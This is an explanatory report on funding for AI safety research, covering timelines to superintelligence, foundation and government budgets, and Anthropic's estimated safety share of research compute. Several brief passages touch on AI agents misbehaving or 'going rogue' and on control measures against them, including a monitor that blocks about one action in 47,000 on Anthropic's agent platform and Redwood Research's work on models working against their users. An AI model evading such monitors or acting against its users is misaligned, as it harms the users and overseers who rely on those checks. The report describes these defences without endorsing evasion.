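# Funding for AI safety, and whether safeguards will be ready before superintelligence

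## What is funded and what it means to be in time

AI safety research aims mainly to produce, test or understand ways of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies pay for it. Part of the money goes to present-day problems, such as chatbots that help fraudsters write to their victims. But much of the argument about how much to spend concerns superintelligence, which does not exist yet. Superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work. Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus are setting up, says in its launch post that superintelligence may arrive within a few years, and that it is unclear whether the work of making it safe will be ready by then.

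### Safeguards and the research behind them

A safeguard is any technique or practice that prevents an AI system from causing serious harm, either by its own action or through misuse. Safeguards vary widely, and an AI assistant that handles bank customers' accounts can illustrate most kinds. The developer trains the model to refuse requests to move money out of a stranger's account. Before release, testers spend weeks trying to persuade it to comply anyway. Other researchers examine the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, looking for patterns that accompany false statements. Once the assistant is in use, a second program checks each transfer it proposes and holds unusual ones for a clerk to review. The developer also keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) on machines from which no single employee can copy them, since a thief could use them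 to train the refusals away. Finally, a law requires the developer to report serious failures to a regulator, which can order the model off the market.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including where nobody is checking. Unchecked situations are the hard part, because testers can watch the bank assistant only in the situations they think of and must trust that its good behaviour carries over to the rest. Resolution says its research seeks principled reasons to believe that alignment seen under controlled conditions will carry over to long real-world tasks, where control is weak. Earlier definitions were more demanding. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in 2014 called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values", and notes that people disagree,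 even with themselves, about what those values are. Defining alignment by intentions avoids some of that disagreement, but leaves open whose intentions should count.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, distinguishes capability research from safety research by their effects. Capability research produces more powerful models and better ways of building them, while safety research lowers the chance that those models do damage. Both need compute, the processing capacity used to train, run and study models, and so does serving paying customers. A chip running a safety experiment is not available for capability research or for serving customers during that time.

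The line between safety and capability research is often less clear in a laboratory than on paper, because a method that gets a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer and easier to sell. A capability gain from safety work is usually called a spillover. Gan points out that outsiders such as cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or only running one, but find it harder to tell safety research from capability research. Any figure for "safety spending" therefore depends on someone's judgement about what counts as safety research.

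### Who pays, and what each payer can buy

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models of its day, can study a model months before anyone else sees it, observe its training, and change it. Resolution acknowledges that joining an AI company would have solved its problems with model access, security and visibility into training. It also expects outsiders' access to get worse. Some of the strongest models now stay unreleased for long periods, and a company may be unwilling to share one with a nonprofit whose security is poor, or unable to share it if others also have a say in who gets access.

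Foundations can fund safety research that is independent of the AI companies. Resolution's founders chose to stay outside the companies partly because they might find that alignment is very difficult, and they think it is easier to say so loudly from outside. They also think most safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, nearly all of them experimental, and that researchers who join on the promise of doing something else get drawn into urgent work on the next model. The founders are raising money for the alternative, so they have an interest in making this case, but the incentive they describe is plausible. A donor with no product to ship can wait longer for results and can fund work that may produce unwelcome ones.

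A foundation can fund a better test and a company can adopt it, but only a government can require the company's competitors to adopt it too, or tax them if they don't. Governments also have a reason to pay that foundations and companies lack. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) calls the reduction of threats to humanity's survival a global public good, which benefits people whether or not they contributed. Private payers tend to fund too little of such goods, since each bears the whole cost of its contribution but receives only a small share of the benefit.

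The three kinds of funder depend on one another more than this division implies. Some of Resolution's staff come from a government team that ran a £30 million grant programme. Resolution wants to raise $100–150 million initially, and at least ten times as much if its first results are good. It will also need companies' models for its work.

### Two uncertain dates

For safeguards to be "in time", they have to be mature before superintelligence arrives. That makes two dates, and nobody knows either.

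Forecasts for superintelligence usually start with a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that roughly matches people across most cognitive work, and add an estimate of the time from AGI to superintelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the two best-known models of this type. One projects when computing power will reach some threshold, typically an estimate of the brain's capacity, and newer trend data have moved its central date from around 2040 to around 2030. The other, by the researcher Tom Davidson, also includes the feedback that begins when AI systems speed up AI research. Its output depends mostly on how much of that research AI can take over, which is uncertain. According to the review, no one has systematically replicated or stress-tested either model.

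The date for safeguards is vaguer still. Models of the race tend to assume a learning curve. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where two states compete to deploy AGI, the probability $\pi$ that the system is aligned depends on the time $\tau$ spent on safety research before deployment. With no research it is close to zero; with unlimited research it approaches one; and each further year adds less than the year before. The simplest curve of that shape is

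$$\pi(\tau) = 1 - e^{-\lambda\tau},$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of learning. If five years of research brought the probability to one half, ten would bring it to three quarters and fifteen to seven eighths. The shape is an assumption and nobody has measured it for AI. It does bring out something awkward, which is that a curve like this has no point at which safeguards are finished. Somebody has to say what probability is good enough, and the date follows from that choice.

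Safeguards also have to keep up with new models, because one that works on today's may fail on next year's. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that captures this better than a pair of dates does. In it, overall AI research pushes a capability frontier outward, safety research pushes a safety range outward, and the danger is that the frontier gets beyond the range. The picture also includes capability restraint, the ability to hold the frontier back. A race shortens the time available for safety research at each level of capability, and it gives developers a reason to move people and AI labour away from safety.

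Most obviously, funding can help develop mature safeguards sooner by paying for more researchers and compute. But there may be a limit to how much of the work researchers can do before AGI exists. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) divides the time to deployment into the wait until AGI is technically possible and any deliberate pause after that. During the wait, researchers can study only precursors. Once the real system exists, they can examine it directly and perhaps use it for safety research. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety progress will be very fast for some weeks or months, stay fast for about a year, and then slow over a long period. If he is right, the most important funding is whatever is available in those first months.

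Giving safety more resources can also delay superintelligence, depending on where the resources come from. Gan models a developer that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers, and asks whether customers or capability research should give some up to safety. New capabilities still arrive on schedule if the compute comes from customers, but they arrive later if it comes from capability research. The slowdown is less than proportional to the cut in compute, since in the baseline case halving capability research's share reduces the pace of progress to about 71 percent of what it was. The slower pace gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but the world also spends longer with each dangerous model along the way, and every month of that carries some risk.

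The remaining option is to improve whatever safeguards exist when superintelligence arrives. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes it as plausible that very capable AGI arrives before 2030 and concludes that developers need an "anytime" approach, one they could put in place on short notice if that happens. Such spending buys partial protection and also information, which Bostrom treats as a separate good. A test doesn't make a system any less dangerous, but it may persuade the owner not to release it. The tests in his model can distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk of catastrophe from a 20 percent one. Even such crude tests improve the expected outcome, provided that whoever decides on the launch is willing to act on a bad result.

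Superintelligence may have no single arrival date. Bostrom allows that it could come through a long run of small advances and deployments, and uses a single launch because it makes the trade-offs easier to see. The date superintelligence arrives is also not independent of the date safeguards are ready. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of how AI might progress beyond human level, suggests that poor alignment may itself hold capability back, since developers cannot make good use of an uncontrollable system for automated research. If so, some successes in safety research would bring superintelligence nearer.

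### What counts as mature

People who call a safeguard ready can mean at least three things: that the technique has been described and works on paper or on a small model, that researchers have shown it to work at the frontier, on the most capable systems in use, or that every frontier developer uses it. A mature safeguard has evidence that it works at the frontier and is applied there. Because one careless developer could be enough to cause a disaster, a safeguard is in time only if every frontier developer applies it.

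A good deal of alignment theory exists but is not yet in use. One example is the asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training and data. Resolution says that theorists have such proofs for some simple learning algorithms but none for neural networks, which all frontier models are built on. It adds that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet changed how anyone trains models at frontier scale.

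The stages can also happen out of order. Resolution calls reinforcement learning from human feedback today's primary alignment technique. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. The technique is widely used, but evidence that it will work for much stronger systems is missing. Resolution says the companies' methods work but give little insight into when they will stop working.

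Getting every developer to use a safeguard is a different problem from proving that it works, and research grants do little to solve it. Nielsen observes that building one AI system to respect human values does not make an enemy's system respect them. He adds that small teams can often outdo a frontier system only a few years after a huge team built it, so the number of developers who need to use a safeguard keeps growing.

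### Differential technological development

The idea of changing the order in which technologies arrive predates the current concern with AI. *Existential Risks* named it differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Bostrom thought that a watertight ban on a feasible technology that promises large profits is probably impossible, but that people can still influence how fast it arrives and what arrives before it. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* restates the idea as a general principle and applies it to the development of machine superintelligence.

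*Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) distinguishes defensive, safety and substitute technologies. A defensive technology protects against a threat, as a vaccine protects against a pathogen. A safety technology makes a risky technology itself less harmful, and a substitute replaces it, as low-emission energy replaces coal. Most AI safeguards are safety technologies, so the people building them need access to the dangerous technology.

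The principle is hard to apply. The 2002 paper lists superintelligence among the technologies worth getting early, because it could help with other threats such as nanotechnology. Nielsen doubts that many people would now count building it as protective. He also considers other hard cases, such as missile shields, which block an attack but may also tempt their owner to strike first. He concludes that someone independent needs to keep re-examining whether a given line of work is protective. This matters for anyone giving out grants based on the principle, since a safety project with a large spillover could fail that test. Nielsen also thinks the original paper dismisses bans too quickly, since a ban, like a lock, can be useful even if it won't stop everyone.

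*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) points out that scaling a technology slowly leaves time for laws and technical remedies. It also allows that harms may become harder to fix as the technology spreads, which would make time more valuable early on. But *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay eventually stops helping, because if alignment research has diminishing returns, another year of it will at some point remove less risk than other dangerous technologies add. The same paper doubts that countries could easily coordinate on a delay.

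People who use these terms the same way still disagree about what to do. Some want far more money for safety research now, because they think a shortage of funds is holding back work that could succeed. Others expect human researchers to be too slow at any budget, and would have AI systems do most of the safety research. Those who doubt that safeguards can catch up at the present pace would slow capability research to give safety researchers more time. Some don't accept that there is a single deadline, and would build safeguards gradually as failures appear in each new use of AI.

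## What foundations and governments spend

Private philanthropy supplies most of the AI safety money that does not come from AI companies, and more than half of it comes from one organisation, Coefficient Giving. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funds technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training programmes, events and career support that bring people into the field). It committed $168 million to this work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

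A few very large grants account for much of the growth. The biggest is $160 million for Resolution, more than the $100–150 million its founders first set out to raise. Resolution says that $108 million of this is a base and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. The base includes a small budget for grants to other research groups. Redwood Research, a nonprofit known for its work on controlling models that may be working against their users, gets more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, gets $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient gave it in the previous four years.

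These figures are commitments, which are counted in full in the year a funder makes them. Redwood's grant averages about $35 million a year and Epoch's about $23 million. If Coefficient's average grant ran for two years, $1 billion of new commitments would give researchers about $500 million a year, on top of any remaining payments from earlier grants. So the increase from $351 million to $1 billion probably overstates how much more money organisations have to spend in 2026, though it does show how much more they can plan on.

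Some of the money also pays for work that isn't safety research in the strict sense. Epoch measures how fast AI is advancing, which helps people decide what to do but does not produce a safeguard. Fieldbuilding produces researchers, some of whom will later work on safeguards while others join AI companies to do something else. Coefficient's totals don't separate these uses, so any figure for the research share is a guess.

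### Promised and published at the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could in time outspend Coefficient. Its largest promise is $25 billion, shared between AI resilience and life sciences. Wojciech Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* gives no timeline for that money beyond "the years ahead". The foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, divides that sum among four programmes: life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and support for communities.

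AI resilience, the programme that Zaremba heads, is broader than AI safety. It includes defences against engineered pandemics, protection for critical computer systems, and research on how AI affects young people. Only the remaining area, AI model safety, matches what most people in the field mean by safety. It covers independent testing of models, ways to verify that companies deploy them safely, and alignment research. In June 2026 Zaremba said the resilience grants then being finalised totalled more than $130 million, and promised to share them publicly soon.

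By 1 November the foundation had still not published a list of those grants, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund is an online platform where donors fund proposed projects, and its bulletin tracks the field's main funders. The bulletin also cites a September report in the trade publication Inside Philanthropy that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes and approved grant agreements worth over $750 million. The $1 billion goal counts agreements, so the foundation could meet it before paying out most of the money.

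Manifund estimates the foundation's AI safety giving in 2026 at $250 million, which may be too high. If the four resilience areas shared that sum equally, model safety would get a little over $60 million, less than Coefficient gave Redwood in one grant. Until the list appears, nobody outside the foundation can say whether model safety's actual share is larger or smaller.

### Thirteen funders and $1.85 billion

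Manifund lists what each of thirteen funders, including itself, gave in 2025 and what it expects each to give in 2026. The last column of the table below gives the basis for each 2026 figure, and the totals are simple sums.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Its own forecast of commitments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Estimate from announced plans |
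| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target in hiring material, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Its own upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Fundraising plan in a job advert |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Private communication to Manifund |
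| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Estimate; awards not yet announced |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Grants to 1 November, scaled up to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | Pledge of €50m over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Donations to 1 November, scaled up to a year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2m | $4m | Money left when its predecessor closed |
| **Sum** | **about $566m** | **about $1,852m** | |

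Manifund warns that some money appears in more than one row of the table. Coefficient gave BlueDot, a training organisation that now also makes grants, $25.6 million over three years. The Tactical Opportunities Fund, which fills urgent gaps for a group of donors, makes some of its grants through Manifund's platform. The Transformative AI Fund's predecessor put about $2 million of its remaining money into Lightcone Commons, where donors share a panel of evaluators, and that sum appears under both names. These overlaps are small. Removing all three would lower the total by less than $20 million, even if every dollar BlueDot gave away had come from Coefficient.

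A bigger problem is that the column mixes grants with targets. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, said on an old recruitment page that it aimed to move $200 million in 2026, but has since said only that 2026 should be "substantially bigger" than 2025. Astralis, which funds AI safety and governance work in Europe and Asia, had raised more than $60 million by August and planned to reach about $100 million by December, but its goal of making $100 million in grants is for 2027. Macroscopic's limit of $100 million also covers animal welfare and work on democracy. For the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund gives $40 million in its bulletin but estimates $25 million in its grants database.

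A more cautious total uses the lower figure wherever Manifund records one: $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the 2025 level for Longview, the $60 million already raised for Astralis, and $25 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund. The sum falls to about $1.54 billion, still far above the 2025 total. Coefficient's $1 billion forecast makes up nearly two-thirds of that, so the reliability of the sum depends mostly on the forecast. By mid-October, Coefficient's public database listed about $287 million of 2026 grants in the two funds that Manifund counts. It left out the grants to Resolution and Redwood and another $10 million for an institute that will bring mathematicians into AI safety. Adding those gives roughly $527 million, so an outsider can identify grants for a little over half of the $1 billion.

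Totals for past years also differ between sources and get revised. Coefficient's figure for 2025 is $351 million, which covers technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Manifund's figure for the same year is $409 million, the sum of two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more generally. The second fund's 2025 total fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks of autumn 2026, apparently because Coefficient re-dated or reclassified some grants. Comparisons between years therefore need a single definition. By Coefficient's own figures, its giving roughly doubled in 2025 and will nearly triple in 2026.

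Some of the thirteen rows share donors. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied the remaining $34 million. Both men also back Lightcone Commons. Moskovitz and Tuna therefore supply more than half of the money in the 2026 column. If the couple decided to stop funding AI safety research, it would affect the field more than if most of the other funders closed.

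The smaller funders add variety. Tallinn's priorities include ways to restrict AI, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also announced a prize of $5–20 million for getting frontier developers to inspect one another's security before they deploy new models. Companies could adopt this practice without new research. BlueDot had made 1,181 "rapid grants" by November, averaging about $3,000, for things like small projects, events and travel. Its grants to people changing careers average about $59,000. One of these might pay for a newcomer's first months in the field, and Resolution's grant would cover about 2,700 of that size.

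Money for individuals and new projects had been getting scarcer before this. The Long-Term Future Fund, which had made 100 to 200 grants a year, made only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million in total. It closed in August 2026, partly because grants to individuals and for policy work were cumbersome to make under its parent organisation. The Transformative AI Fund replaced it. A field's total funding can therefore rise quickly while some people in it find funding harder to get.

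### Government budgets

Governments fund AI safety through several kinds of body, and their published budgets often combine research with testing. The British government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, carries out and funds research, and helps to develop technical standards. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), set its budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, enough to maintain current operations. The plan does not divide the money between research and testing. With any inflation, a flat budget would buy a little less each year.

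That changed in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, included the money in his Budget. The Treasury's announcement doesn't specify how many years the money must cover. It would double the institute's annual budget if spread over two years, or raise it by half if spread over four.

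The institute's £120 million is part of a larger security package. HM Treasury lists £165 million for protection against biological threats, £60 million for AI tools that defend British computer networks, and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Professional Security also reports £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Most of this money buys what Sandbrink and colleagues call defensive technology. A better system for spotting outbreaks helps whether or not an AI system caused them, but it does not make any AI system safer to run. Counting the whole package as AI safety research would make Britain's spending on that research look several times larger than it is.

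The Alignment Project more clearly funds research. It is an international fund for alignment research run by the AI Security Institute, worth over £27 million and supporting about 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. When Canada joined in 2025, the Government of Canada (2025) described grants of up to C$1.8 million, access to more compute than academics usually have, and investment from private funders for commercial ideas. Canada's AI safety institute contributed C$1 million, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. Some of the fund's money is private. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences among the backers, and says that nobody has published how much each contributed. At current exchange rates, the entire fund is less than a quarter the size of Coefficient's grant to Resolution.

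The American counterpart of the British institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. It is part of the Commerce Department, and it tests frontier models and develops standards for evaluating them. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its current budget is about one eight-thousandth of the roughly $81 billion that the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends for the departments and science agencies the bill covers.

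A bill in the House of Representatives would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, believes CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that figure as an amendment and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, agreed at a hearing in July 2026 that more money would help. He said the experts CAISI wants could easily earn more in the private sector, so he hopes to bring them in for limited "tours of duty", FedScoop reports.

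Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and its staff at more than three times. Judging by the two budgets, the funding gap is even wider, since £60 million is close to $80 million. Transformer also found that the safety documents for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered and none that CAISI did. Money and politics are both likely reasons. A larger budget would not have prevented two political interventions in 2026: in April the White House removed CAISI's new head four days into the job, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

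American research money comes from other agencies. DARPA, the defence department's research agency, and the National Science Foundation jointly run a programme called AI Forge, with help from CAISI. It pays university teams to study how models work inside, how to control them, and how to make them reliable and demonstrate that they are. Manifund lists awards of about $1.5 million over one year but no total for the programme. In Britain, ARIA, an agency for ambitious research, is helping Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others to fund work on the safety of interacting AI agents. DSIT plans to give ARIA £220 million in 2026/27, but that covers all of ARIA's work, so the amount for AI safety is unclear.

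The largest of these government commitments to AI safety research is up to C$300 million for LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. Canada and Germany announced the funding in September 2026. LawZero is developing what it calls Scientist AI, a system designed to reason openly and give reliable answers without pursuing goals of its own, which could also act as a guardrail for companies' models (LawZero, 2026). BetaKit wrote that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million, but LawZero itself wrote "up to", so the final sum could be smaller. A year earlier, Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* that LawZero had raised just over US$35 million in total. The full commitment is worth about six times that.

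The C$300 million for LawZero is also partly industrial policy. LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and build computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian firms, and the ministers who announced it spoke of jobs and national control over AI as well as safety. LawZero also expects Scientist AI to speed up scientific discovery, so if the system works, some of the money will have paid for capability. That isn't necessarily a reason against the funding, since a safe system that nobody wants to use would protect few people, but it makes the amount hard to compare with a grant that pays only for alignment theory.

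The governments of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and China also pay for AI safety, as does the European Union, so the British, American, Canadian and German figures are a minimum for government spending. Adding the other budgets would take some care. The European Commission's AI Office, for example, enforces the EU's AI Act, and enforcement may make companies use safeguards without producing new ones. If Britain's £60 million a year, its extra £120 million, the whole Alignment Project, CAISI's budget and all of the LawZero money fell in a single year, they would total about $500 million. Several of those commitments will run for years, so the annual figure is much lower, and one foundation is currently committing more than the British, American, Canadian and German governments combined.

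### Set against AI capital spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Most of the increase is for AI. The thirteen funders plan to spend about 26 cents on AI safety for every $100 of the companies' capital spending. Adding the $500 million from governments raises that to about 32 cents.

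The ratio of philanthropy to capital spending has been improving. In 2025 the foundations' $566 million came to about 14 cents per $100 of capital spending. The cautious total of $1.54 billion for 2026 gives about 21 cents, so philanthropy has grown faster than capital spending even if several of the plans fall short. There are no 2025 figures for Astralis and GTR, but their giving was probably too small to change this trend. Astralis had deployed a little over $30 million in its first 18 months. GTR, which has supported groups since 2023, publishes no totals, but even its new pledge comes to only about $10 million a year.

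The comparison is limited as evidence because capital spending buys buildings and chips that last for years, and much of that capacity serves customers, including some who don't use frontier models. Some of it also runs the companies' own safety research. Alignment theory needs far fewer chips than training a frontier model, so there's no reason to think the right ratio is close to one to one. It would be better to compare spending on safety research with spending on capability research, but that requires figures from inside the companies.

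The gap matters most where safety nonprofits and AI developers compete for the same chips and the same small group of researchers. A nonprofit that wants to run large experiments rents chips in a market where four buyers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Resolution plans to pay well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer, but accepts that it still won't match the shares that frontier developers can give their staff. Because of this competition, Coefficient Giving now encourages the groups it funds to ask for bigger compute budgets and higher salaries. Part of the rise in safety funding will therefore go to higher prices for work that researchers were already doing.

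### Donations that may follow

Many people in the field expect much more money soon from fortunes made in AI. Resolution predicts an "enormous influx" through the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic goes public. Founders and employees of a private company may be rich on paper but have few chances to turn their shares into donations. A public listing makes that much easier.

Several steps remain between a listing and a safety grant, and any of them could fail. The listing has to happen, and the share price has to hold up until the owners can sell. The owners must then decide to give the money away soon instead of keeping it, and to give it to AI safety instead of, say, medicine or education. The OpenAI Foundation has committed only part of its $25 billion to AI resilience, with the rest going to life sciences. Its wealth also depends on the value of OpenAI. A crash in AI shares could shrink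 the donations just when they were due, although it might also slow capability research.

Recent forecasts of giving have been wrong in both directions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its 2026 main round to distribute $14–28 million and recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons first planned for $15–25 million and now expects about $45 million. In both cases the donors had already committed to a process and had money ready to give. Promises made further ahead have been less reliable. Manifund notes that the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, that the money seems never to have arrived, and that the promise has since disappeared from the fund's website. Donations that depend on a future share sale look more like the Navigation Fund's promise than like the first two cases.

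New donors have begun to appear, but so far they are giving modest amounts. The GTR fund's €50 million comes from Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, and will be spent over three to seven years. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, most of the large funders in the table were supporting the field before the current boom. The rise from 2025 to 2026 comes mainly from existing donors giving more.

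Coefficient Giving says it is unclear how much new donors will give or when, but it is already preparing for their money. It reasons that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years, and groups that grow now will be able to use the later donations well. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, which looks for people to found new AI safety organisations and offers them between $200,000 and more than $200 million. But salaries and compute bills will continue whether or not the new donors arrive. If they come late, or give to something else, Coefficient will have to keep funding a much larger field or let part of it shrink.

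## What AI companies spend

Companies publish very little about what they spend on safety research. The most useful figure available comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in one sample week of July 2026 went to safety work. The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Soni reports it in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

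### Why the accounts don't show it

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a registration statement, which American regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. In it, Gan reports, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and says it plans compute in total rather than by workload. The accounts record what the chips cost but not what ran on them. Salaries might be easier to separate, but Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in an earlier draft of the filing, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It did tell investors that the returns on that spending are unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

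Even a company that tracked every workload would have to decide what counts as safety. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal research platform, and a monitoring system screened each action before the agent took it. Soni reports that the system made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, which works out to roughly 20,000 blocked actions. Because the system protects the world from misbehaving agents and also protects Anthropic's code from incompetent ones, its running costs could reasonably count as either safety spending or an ordinary cost of doing research with agents.

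A company can also give up sales for the sake of safety. As Gan notes, Anthropic says in the filing that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of models so that safety measures could keep up. A month's delay may cost far more in lost sales than a large research team costs in wages, but it wouldn't appear in any research budget.

A company's audience also affects how it describes these costs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi argues that the filing plays down how much Anthropic is willing to pay for safety, because the company wants to look normal to investors. In a post for the general public, Anthropic has an incentive to play up that willingness, so it helps to know how the company arrived at its 6 percent.

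### Six percent of one week

Anthropic's estimate covers a sample week from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). It relies on best-effort labels of each workload's purpose, Gan writes. Anthropic calls the figure conservative because it counted work as capability when it advanced safety and capability equally. The company also warns that compute is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people than on chips, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

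Those points suggest the true effort is larger than 6 percent. But the people who labelled the work had some discretion, and the share in a single week can be unusually high or low. If a large training run fell in that week, for example, the safety share would look small even if nobody had cut safety research. Anthropic intends to publish the measures regularly, which would show whether July was typical. It also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access to internal data so they can monitor figures like this one.

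News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. Soni, Business Today and The Indian Express describe it as safety's share of the compute used for research that AI systems carried out themselves. EconoTimes describes it as the share of all research compute that went to AI-driven research, whether or not that research concerned safety. The first reading has more support, although the three reports that share it may not be independent. If it is right, safety received a larger share of compute in Anthropic's AI-driven research than in the rest of its research, where the share must have been below 6 percent.

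### From a share to dollars

The registration statement allows a rough conversion into dollars. The figures below come from the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which estimates the third and fourth rows from the filing.

| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All workloads | $2.33bn | $8.95bn |
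| Serving paying customers | $1.02bn | $2.38bn |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12bn | $0.64bn |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20bn | $5.93bn |

Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $360 million for the half-year. Gan puts Anthropic's compute bill for the second quarter alone at $5.56 billion, four times as much as a year earlier. If the same proportions held in that quarter, safety research was using compute at a rate of nearly $900 million a year, close to the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in all of 2026.

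This conversion applies one week's share to six months of spending. It also treats the row for training, research and internal use as all research, when some of it is staff using Claude for office work. And it leaves out salaries, which could be as large as the compute spending. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi. As an illustration, if 500 of them worked on safety and each cost the company $1 million a year, they would add $500 million a year to the total.

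The recorded cost of safety compute is also lower than what the chips could have earned. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in almost $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving paying customers, and it says demand exceeds its available compute. At that average rate, $360 million of safety compute would have brought in about $2.4 billion if sold to customers. The actual loss is probably smaller, because additional customers may pay less than the average and partners take a cut of some sales.

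Chips and researchers, rather than cash, limit the safety share at Anthropic. The company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, or roughly seventy times what the thirteen funders in the previous section's table expect to give in 2026. A larger safety budget would need to take chips and researchers from other work or wait for new ones. More chips are on order, and Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver. If the 6 percent estimate is right, safety research currently takes about 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute. The same share of $103 billion would be about $4 billion a year, even if Anthropic gave safety no higher priority.

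### Estimates for the whole industry

The same conversion doesn't work for other developers. Gan collects estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60 percent of Anthropic's in 2025. These figures combine safety and capability research. An industry total based on Anthropic's 6 percent would be guesswork, because it would assume that every company spends the same share of its research budget on safety.

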